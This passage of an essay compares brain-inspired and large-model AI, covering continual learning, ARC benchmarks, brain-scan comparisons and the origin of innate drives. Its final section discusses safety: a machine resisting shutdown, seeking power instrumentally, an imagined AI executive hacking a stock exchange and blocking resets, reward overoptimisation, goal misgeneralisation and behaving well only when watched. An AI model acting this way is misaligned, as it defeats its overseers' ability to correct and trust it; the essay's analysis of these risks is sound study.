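However, Meta had to train the model only once, and copies of it can serve millions of people, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Once a model is trained, the brain's advantage can disappear. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, which a brain uses in under a minute. If the answer saves someone ten minutes of thought, the machine has used less energy than the brain would have, though long tasks use much more. The brain's low power use may also owe more to its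 hardware than to its learning algorithm. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Tony Zador says he thinks development and evolution could suggest ways to learn from less data, and that spikes, the brief pulses neurons exchange, could save energy.

### Learning after training

People who start a new job usually get better at it for months. *Ways LLMs do and don't seem like the human brain* notes that the cortex's synapses keep changing, whereas developers normally freeze an LLM's connections when training ends. Suri gives the example of telling a chatbot that Jane's sister Mary has had a baby called Allen. The chatbot can work out that Jane is Allen's aunt, but only while the sentence is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Newer systems save past conversations and look them up when needed. This works well for facts such as a baby's name but may not work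 for skills, since nobody learns to play the violin just by rereading lesson notes.

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI can learn fully continuously, although many researchers think a large enough LLM won't need to. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how widely opinions differed in 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought it might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

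Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people who have it. A commenter replies that any system that can gain new knowledge and skills is learning, whatever the mechanism, and points to a method that Sakana AI released in February 2026. The method converts a document into a small set of changes to a model's connections, so the model can use the document without rereading it. This is more like learning than keeping notes is, but it is far from months of practice in which each new skill depends on earlier ones. Monty's ability to learn 77 objects in turn with little forgetting is encouraging for the brain-inspired approach, but Monty has learned only shapes and colours.

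### Finding the principles

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 27 researchers, including Zador, Richards, Hawkins, LeCun and Marblestone, called for more investment in basic research that joins neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare artificial animals with real ones. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam.

People who doubt that AI needs neuroscience often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* repeats two replies from Zador and his co-authors: the Wright brothers studied birds closely, and aeronautical engineers don't aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. The first reply is better, because engineers who want a machine to match human abilities may still find a different way to produce them. The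 Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that digital computers can perform a much wider range of mathematical operations than neurons, and that AI advances with computer hardware while neuroscience moves slowly.

The history of reward-prediction errors partly supports each side. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed their mathematical account of learning from these errors before Wolfram Schultz and others showed that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way. They drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn and didn't need to know which neurons were involved. This suggests that engineers can find a principle the brain uses without knowing its circuits, but also that they may not need neuroscientists to find it.

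In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, traced citations between the two fields and found a real but narrow connection. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts, and he thinks the methods behind AI's recent successes owe neuroscience "surprisingly little". The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page lists a commentary arguing that citations miss the influence of people who move between the fields. That is probably true of the past, but copying the cortex would require new discoveries. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credits the last decade of large-scale neuroscience with better atlases, tools and models. That research has not yet produced a learning algorithm that can replace backpropagation in large networks. Predictive coding, the best-known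 candidate, still struggles to match backpropagation in deep networks.

### What large models have achieved

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argued that intelligent machines would need to learn continuously, learn by moving, use many models of the world and store knowledge in reference frames. Engineers have not deliberately built LLMs this way, so the progress of LLMs tests whether machines need these features to be intelligent.

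ARC-AGI-3 is a relevant benchmark because it consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the context.

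Astra explores a game in a way Hawkins could call learning by moving, but it does so without the cortical machinery he thought necessary. His list therefore looks less like a set of requirements than it did in 2021. The difference between the two scores does suggest that memory is still a weak point, since Astra's performance depended heavily on how the software handled the record of what Astra had already tried.

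Byrnes sets a much harder test. He asks whether an AI could, with no human help, write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He thinks today's LLMs fall "wildly, comically short".

Language models have been getting closer to general intelligence by at least one measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than that.

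Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), it would reach 10,000 hours in about three years. If it doubles every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would take about five and a half years. But this extrapolation may be badly wrong. METR's tasks have clear goals and are mostly in software, while a founder has to choose goals and keep learning about customers and rivals. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is poor for someone running a company.

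Byrnes's more basic objection is that LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, so they can't work things out far beyond what people already know. The strongest evidence against this is recent AI work in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. If mathematicians confirm that a good share of the results are new and important, Byrnes's objection will be hard to defend in that field. He could still reply that mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check a proof.

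AI agents have done less well at research whose results can't be checked automatically. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A brain-inspired system may score well because of parts that have nothing to do with the brain. In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which it said was inspired by the way the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out details. It has only 27 million parameters, and Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured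 grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of HRM on puzzles that were not public. HRM solved 32% of them, which is impressive for such a small model, but only 2% of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points, although they had not tuned the transformer. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain some of the difference.

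Three other features accounted for most of the score:

- HRM feeds its answer back into itself and refines it. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Refinement helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one pass at the test.
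- It practises on altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Sapient used 1,000 copies, but 300 worked almost as well.
- It trains on the example pairs from the puzzles that it will later have to solve. With these alone, and none of the 560 other training tasks, it still scored 31% on the public puzzles.

HRM was therefore mostly learning each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, rather than learning to reason in general. It also relies on a code that identifies each puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training data.

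Later work made the two modules look even less important. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model uses a single network with about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. This model also gets help from outside the network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributes a substantial part of its score to solving altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. By comparison, ARC Prize reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, a large general-purpose model, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Sapient's version of the brain's hierarchy did little for HRM, though the brain itself may well need one.

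### Whether large models have become brain-like anyway

Engineers might have arrived at something like the brain's method without copying it. LLMs learn by prediction, and according to many theories the cortex does too. Learning this way doesn't require anyone to label the data.

Researchers look for a deeper resemblance by giving the same sentences to a language model and to people in a brain scanner. They fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the activity inside the model, then test it on sentences they held back. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

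Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes a newer paper that researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech presented in November 2025. They followed models through training and found that the match with the brain's language network developed along with the models' grasp of grammar, but was much less closely related to their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. This makes sense if, as brain scans suggest, the language network does little of the brain's reasoning. But it also means a good match with that network is not evidence that a model thinks as people do.

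Some matches between LLMs and brain scans may reflect only when the scans were taken. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that if researchers split neighbouring scans between the data used to fit a formula and the data used to test it, a formula that uses only which scans were close in time can outperform one based on an LLM.

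Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, at York University in Toronto, tested how well primate neurons predict the internal features of vision models, as well as the reverse. UA.News' *AI and brain mechanisms differ, researchers find* reports that they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces. The models predicted the neurons' responses well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting many of the models' features. The researchers found no such imbalance between one brain and another. The models therefore seem to represent much of what those neurons do, and a good deal more. The features that matched the brain better also predicted behaviour better, so the resemblance is not just a statistical accident.

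Even with a perfect match, LLMs and brains would use their predictions differently. An LLM predicts what a person would write next, then writes it. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in biology works that way. If we expect a friend to complain about the weather, we don't start complaining ourselves. Supporters of active inference think the brain turns some predictions into actions, but those are predictions about one's own body. LLM developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so imitation explains less of what the newest models do than it did for earlier ones.

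### Forecasts

Marblestone says a learning system needs an architecture, a learning rule and training signals that determine what it learns. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two, and he expects neuroscience to contribute most to the third. If he is right, Hawkins is studying the wrong part of the brain, because many of the training signals come from below the cortex.

*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview in The Transmitter with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. Its introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI new ideas in the long term. LeCun does not think LLMs can lead to human-level intelligence.

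In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expected true AGI within "the next decade or two". He argues that businesses have been slow to benefit from AI because the models still lack important abilities, not just because new technology takes time to spread. In support, he quotes Byrnes's observation that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly.

Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051, counting from 2026), but says it could take more or less time than that. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how much of the cortex's algorithm is left to discover. Byrnes also expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design whether or not they study the brain, so his forecast could come true even if Astera's and Flourish's neuroscience contributes nothing.

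The case for copying the brain would be much stronger if a component taken from it improved a large system with the same data and computing power. ARC Prize tried a small-scale comparison of this kind with HRM. The case would also be stronger if a brain-inspired system learned an unfamiliar job over several months and kept its old skills, while LLM agents with the same experience stopped improving. If an LLM agent learned a job this way first, or ran a growing company for years without help, there would be little reason to think general intelligence requires copying the brain. Engineers might get an LLM to do these things by adding continual learning and a separate model of the world. Both sides would then claim success, and it would matter whether the ideas for those additions had come from neuroscience.

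## Where a brain's drives come from, and which of them a machine would need

If Marblestone is right that neuroscience can teach AI most about training signals, the parts of the brain that matter most to AI are those that produce rewards. A machine with a copied cortex would need some substitute for them. Whether it would also develop hunger, jealousy or fear depends on where those motives come from in animals.

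### Drives, desires and goals

Hunger is an innate drive, part of the reward function that evolution built into the brain. A liking for a particular cake is a learned desire, because nobody has it before tasting the cake or at least hearing about it. A plan to bake the cake on Saturday is an explicit goal, which combines the desire with knowledge of recipes, ovens and shops.

Byrnes's example of a learned desire is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake covered in marzipan. Human genes contain nothing about marzipan, but they can make sweet, fatty food rewarding to a hungry person, who learns from experience to want the cake. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes makes the same claim about "higher" desires, such as those for compassion and justice. He thinks they come directly or indirectly from innate drives, though he isn't claiming that the brain has a justice circuit. If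 people had no innate drives that made fairness attractive, he thinks, they could understand justice perfectly well and not care about it.

An engineer who builds a brain-like machine writes only the innate drives. The machine acquires its desires and goals as it learns, so the engineer controls them only indirectly.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, amygdala and striatum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs reflexes, regulates the body, and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's might learn in much the same way, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the person to impress colleagues because their steering subsystems reward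 different things.

The theory explains why mammals have two visual systems. Mice run from birds overhead without having to learn it. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot connect a bird detector in the visual cortex to the circuit for running away, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will respond to birds. The innate reaction relies instead on a detector in the superior colliculus, in the brainstem.

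Learned concepts raise the same difficulty. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His hypothalamus has no representation of "scientist", so it is unclear how it could respond. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, most of them in and around the striatum, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each one receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to give more weight to those that help predict a particular reaction, such as crying or salivating. Once a person has eaten cake, the thought of eating it produces a prediction of sweetness, which the steering subsystem can react to without any concept of cake.

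Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One of them estimates valence, or how good or bad a thought is overall. Thoughts with high valence last longer and can lead to action, while the brain quickly drops those with low valence.

### How a cake acquires value

Temporal-difference learning, the method Sutton and Barto developed, shows how value spreads from a reward to whatever comes before it. The learner stores a value V for each situation, which estimates the reward still to come. When one situation leads to another, the learner calculates a reward-prediction error:

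δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on the way and γ is a discount for delay. The learner then changes V(now) by some fraction of δ.

Suppose that fraction is a half, γ is 0.9, the taste of the cake is worth 10 and every value starts at zero. Someone bakes the cake, looks at a slice and eats it. The first time, going from baking the cake to looking at the slice produces no error, because both have a value of zero. Eating the slice produces an error of 10, so the value of looking at the slice rises by half of that, to 5.

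The second time the person bakes, the slice already has a value of 5. The error for baking is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its value rises to 2.25, although baking brought no reward. Eating the slice now produces an error of only 5, which raises the slice's value to 7.5. After a third cake, baking is worth 4.5. If the person keeps baking, the value of the slice approaches 10 and the value of baking approaches 9, while the errors shrink towards zero.

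Schultz and his colleagues saw this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, which fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and they paused if the juice failed to arrive. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, which suggests that the dopamine activity causes learning rather than merely accompanying it.

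Someone who has eaten one slice of cake at a party can want to bake a cake without ever having baked one. If cake has a value of 5 to them, and they know that baking produces cake, they can work out that baking has a slightly lower value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This is model-based reinforcement learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain uses some version of it. He suggests that value also spreads from one thought to another. Idle thoughts of cake often come before plans to get some, and plans come before eating, so a promising plan feels better than a daydream. He admits that he has no rigorous model of how this spreading works.

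Stored values can't explain everything. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt, and the next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. The water had always tasted disgusting to them, so simple temporal-difference learning predicts that they would still avoid the lever. Byrnes's explanation is that a Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem, which monitors the body's salt, now gave that prediction a positive value.

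### Cells for hunger, fighting and parenting

Much of the evidence that drives originate in the hypothalamus comes from optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on. The best-studied cells are AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that they become much more active when an animal goes without food. Stimulating them makes mice search for food and eat intensely, and inhibiting them stops mice from eating. Drugs that imitate gut hormones called incretins, including several obesity treatments, seem to work partly through these cells. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, stimulating the neurons restored some of the appetite the drugs had suppressed.

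Adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons starve within days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. But *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying the same cells in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. Other circuits can evidently take over if the cells are lost early enough, so hunger is not simply the activity of one group of cells.

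The evidence on aggression is similar. *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (2011) reports that stimulating one small area made male mice attack females and inanimate objects as well as other males, while silencing it reversibly reduced fighting between males. The same cells can take part in more than one behaviour. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* describes an experiment in which weak stimulation of some of them made mice mount and strong stimulation made them attack. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* says researchers have found related areas, also linked to aggression, in every species they have studied, including humans.

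The most striking results concern parenting. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. Wu, Autry and colleagues studied hypothalamic cells that become active when mice care for young (*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, 2014). Without stimulation, the males attacked in 18 of 19 trials. Activating the cells with light stopped the attacks in 16 of 18 trials, and the males often groomed the pups instead. They also destroyed these cells in other males, which then mated. Three weeks later, only 14% of the males that had lost more than half the cells cared for pups, compared with 75% of normal males.

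A drive must make an animal want something, so a circuit that triggers grooming might be only a reflex. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the parenting cells coordinate motivation as well as movement and hormones. Stimulating the branch that runs to the brain's dopamine region made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups. This is close to what Byrnes's theory requires, though it doesn't show that the cells send the kind of reward that would teach a mouse a new skill.

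Marblestone cites two other findings that fit the theory. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, which shows that rewards can depend on something learned. But he calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

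### Animals without a cortex

If drives come from below the cortex, some of them should survive its removal. In 1928 Philip Bard removed the cortex from cats, which afterwards hissed, arched their backs and lashed out at the slightest touch. These rages did not occur when he also removed the back of the hypothalamus. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats whose brainstems they had cut off from everything above, including the hypothalamus. The rats would not look for food, but they swallowed sugar water put in their mouths until they had had enough. They could not learn to avoid a taste that had made them ill. Evidently the brainstem alone could control whether the rats accepted food, but learning a new value for a taste required the forebrain.

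In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton reported that hamsters that lost their neocortex at birth grew up to behave much like other hamsters, playing and looking after their young. But hamsters that also lost some of the older cortex near the midline did not play, and were worse mothers. Social behaviour in hamsters therefore needs more than a hypothalamus and brainstem, although the experiment can't show whether the missing tissue supplied a drive or a skill that the drive relied on.

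### Which objections matter

MacLean is better known for the "triune brain", which he developed in the 1960s and Carl Sagan later popularized. In this theory, the brain evolved in layers, with a reptilian core, an emotional "limbic system" around it and a rational neocortex on top. Biologists have rejected this history because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. This also counts against Hawkins's "old brain" and "new brain", but Byrnes's division does not depend on which parts are older. He thinks both subsystems are older than vertebrates, and points out that smell signals in a fruit fly's brain go to one area that learns and another that controls innate reactions.

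Another objection is that emotion and motivation involve the cortex. People with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes sometimes lie awake without trying to move or speak. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions such as sadness from bodily feelings and learned concepts, and has no separate circuit for each. Evidence like this refutes the idea that the cortex reasons without emotion except when the lower brain occasionally interrupts. But in Byrnes's model, cortical damage should affect motivation, because the cortex produces the thoughts that the steering subsystem rewards. He also doesn't expect English words for emotions to match innate circuits.

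His claim would face a stronger objection if the cortex produced its own reward, as it might in the case of curiosity. If the cortex constantly calculates prediction errors, reducing them might be rewarding without any signal from lower brain regions. Byrnes replies that some circuit must turn the cortex's activity into a reward, and that in the examples he knows, it makes most sense to count that circuit as part of the brainstem or hypothalamus. He concedes that this is partly about labelling. For an engineer, the label matters less than whether curiosity comes with the learning algorithm. If it does, a machine that copied only the cortex would be curious whether or not its designer wanted that.

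Some researchers treat drives as predictions about the body. On this view, the brain expects a certain level of blood sugar, and hunger is the error when the level falls or is about to fall. Hunger does involve prediction. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues found that AgRP neurons become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it has eaten. But supporters of this view still have to explain why the brain expects that level and not another. If evolution fixed the level, the expectation is an innate drive described in different terms, just as prior preferences are. The view would threaten the idea of a steering subsystem only if animals learned all their expected levels from experience.

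The most serious threat to this division of the brain is the dispute over whether the cortex learns from scratch. If the cortex contained useful knowledge or preferences at birth, the boundary between the subsystems would be in the wrong place. Drives could still arise in the hypothalamus, but a copy of the cortex might include other drives.

### Three groups of drives

Byrnes sorts the drives a machine might have into three groups: drives any general intelligence needs, other human drives, and new drives that engineers invent.

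Byrnes puts curiosity in the first group because a machine that knows nothing may never come across a reward by chance. DeepMind's early Atari program scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to reach the first points. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and its average score passed that of human players. Byrnes thinks a machine needs this drive mainly at the start. Later, it can seek information because it has learned that this helps it achieve other things.

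A machine driven only by curiosity can waste its time. Programs rewarded for finding things they can't predict tend to get stuck in front of a screen of random images, which never become predictable. Byrnes imagines a machine that studies the shapes of clouds forever and ignores people. He therefore suggests that a machine may also need a drive to pay attention to people and language. Babies seem to have one. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson reported that newborns turn to follow face-like patterns, and attributed this to circuits below the cortex. A program that recognises speech could give a machine a similar drive by giving it a small reward for listening. The first group may also include signals that help to organise the learning subsystem. Byrnes says he does not know exactly what belongs in it.

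The second group includes hunger, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind love, guilt, status-seeking and a sense of fairness. Pain belongs here too, because people born unable to feel it are often of normal intelligence, though they injure themselves badly and many die young. A robot would also need some way to avoid damage, but its designers could deduct points whenever it was damaged.

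The third group of drives is open-ended. An engineer could reward a machine for raising a company's bank balance, designing a better solar cell or, as with AXIOM, scoring points in a game. Byrnes also includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but he says nobody knows how to write it.

### Whether intelligence needs social instincts

Byrnes's main evidence that a machine could do without social instincts is that some sociopaths are highly capable. He has known a couple well, and says they understood the world, themselves, language and science, and made elaborate plans and carried them out. They could say what was fair or honourable but weren't motivated by it. His other examples of people with general intelligence but without the typical set of drives are autistic people, whose social drives often differ from most people's, and SM, a woman with no working amygdala who feels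 very little fear.

Part of Byrnes's claim has stronger support than his observations of acquaintances. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found almost no relationship between psychopathic traits and general intelligence, so compassion and remorse seem unnecessary for intelligence, at least in an adult.

The argument is weaker for social instincts as a whole. Byrnes accepts that sociopaths have some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. They probably also listened to speech as babies, copied adults and wanted other people's attention. They grew up among people who mostly had normal social instincts and who taught them what they know. We therefore can't tell from adult sociopaths how a child who never had any interest in people would develop.

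*Social agency* makes a related criticism of Byrnes's cake example. Byrnes presents ordering the cake as a plan that his brain worked out from its model of the world. The paper argues that he had learned from other people that someone who wants food can order it. Comparisons with apes suggest that social learning is a large part of human ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

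This makes Byrnes's first group more important and the boundary of his second less clear. A machine that learns as a child does may need an interest in people and a tendency to copy them, but it could have both without caring what happens to anyone. Engineers may also be able to replace these drives by choosing what a machine learns from, which evolution could not do. Language models learned to write without any innate interest in people because their developers gave them little except human writing to learn from.

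### What a machine would inherit

A machine that copied only the learning subsystem would inherit no human drives, except perhaps curiosity. It would have whatever drives its designers added, on purpose or because the machine didn't work without them. The table gives the most likely result if the designers build it by reinforcement learning and make no special effort to copy human nature.

| Drive | Does general intelligence need it? | Would the machine have it by default? |
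|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Probably, early in training | Yes |
| Attention to people and speech | Perhaps, depending on what it learns from | Probably, in some form |
| Hunger, thirst, sexual desire | No | No |
| Pain | No | No, though a robot might have a penalty for damage |
| Disgust, fear of spiders | No | No |
| Rivalry and desire for status | Probably not | No |
| Compassion, guilt, sense of fairness | Probably not | No |
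| Success at a task its designers choose | Not any particular task | Yes |

A machine's drives would depend on its design. A faithful emulation of a person would keep all of that person's drives. A machine that copies each part of the brain in outline, as Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative hopes to build, would have as much of human nature as its programmers wrote into their version of the hypothalamus. A machine trained first on human writing might imitate rivalry or kindness without having a drive for either.

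A machine can lack a drive and still show the behaviour that usually goes with it. Byrnes argues, in a comment on *Value loading in the human brain* (an early version of his cake example), that engineers should not give a robot an innate desire to recharge its battery. A robot that wants to do its job, and knows that it can't with a flat battery, will want to recharge anyway.

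## The argument that a cortex without evolved drives is safe

It does no harm if a robot recharges its battery so that it can go on working. But similar reasoning might lead a more capable machine to stop people from switching it off. Hawkins thinks this could happen only if someone designed the machine to behave that way. In *A Thousand Brains* he argues that machines built on the principles of the neocortex would not threaten humanity's existence of their own accord. His argument has four premises:

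1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model is like a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there.
3. A machine therefore has only the motives its designers give it.
4. Designers can leave out dangerous motives and add safeguards, as they do with other products.

Hawkins gives the example of a car that normally follows the driver's orders but brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle. He also considers the fear that a machine might pursue a goal to harmful lengths and nobody could stop it. He thinks this would require two unlikely things: that the machine accepted our first request but ignored all later ones, and that it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport. He admits that a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could blackmail us, but points out that we already guard against people doing the same by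 requiring more than one person to launch a missile.

If Hawkins is right, engineers who copy the neocortex and leave out the hypothalamus get a safe machine with almost no extra work. He is probably right that it would not inherit rivalry or a desire for status. His critics worry more about motives the machine could acquire without anyone intending it.

### Dominance as an evolved trait

Zador and LeCun reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence no more creates a desire for power than horns do. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates, when clever individuals used their intelligence to gain status and have more offspring. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not evolve this way,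 so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

The article supports this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, while males of both species fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They worry more about autonomous weapons and lost jobs than about machines taking over.

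These examples are good evidence that an intelligent creature need not enjoy power. But people also seek power as a means to other goals. Someone who cares only about cleaning up a river may raise money, recruit allies and run for office, and may dislike all three. The article does not address whether a machine might do the same in pursuit of whatever goal we set.

Natural selection might also start to act on the machines themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he claims that selection will give AIs drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that people decide which AIs to copy, so the process is more like breeding dogs than evolution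 in the wild. Breeders can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced without human control. The comparison with breeding is only partly reassuring, because breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and a clever machine might behave well only when someone is watching.

### The part that judges plans

In his 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a model of the world has no goals of its own, but he doesn't think people will be satisfied with just a model. Hawkins writes that we wouldn't want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. Such robots need goals, so their safety depends on the whole machine, not just the artificial cortex.

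Hawkins illustrates how goals might work with an imaginary conversation inside a hungry person's head. The old brain says it wants food. The neocortex recalls two places to find some, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no feelings about tigers, but the old brain associates them with danger and releases chemicals that make the neocortex drop the idea of crossing the field. Byrnes turns this story into a design for a machine in which a learned model proposes plans and a separate component, which he calls the Judge, scores them.

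Byrnes expects the Judge to be much simpler than the model. If it understood the world as well as the model did, it would need goals of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. But a simple program would have difficulty recognising a good plan for building a Mars colony. Suppose the robots need an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant and can only store values for patterns of activity in the model. Value spreads back from the colony to the oxygen machine and then to the gear, much as it spreads from eating a cake to baking one. The robots can then look for a lubricant without thinking about the colony all the time.

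This design can go wrong if the Judge's rule differs from what the designers want. Byrnes imagines an AI chief executive whose Judge rewards only a higher share price, because shareholders have sued to demand it. The AI makes good decisions for a year or two while it learns, then hacks the stock exchange to set the price to infinity and takes drastic measures to stop anyone from resetting it. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a milder version of this problem. They used one large model to stand in for human judgment, trained other models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly with the imitations. The scores the original model gave these answers rose at first, then fell as the language model learned to exploit the imitations' mistakes.

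The machine's learned values can also diverge from a good rule. In the same year Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the program received a reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran straight past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout, but the program had learned to value reaching the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

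Byrnes uses Hawkins as an example, since his book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins thinks people should resist the motives evolution gave them, yet he doesn't expect a machine to resist the motives its designers give it.

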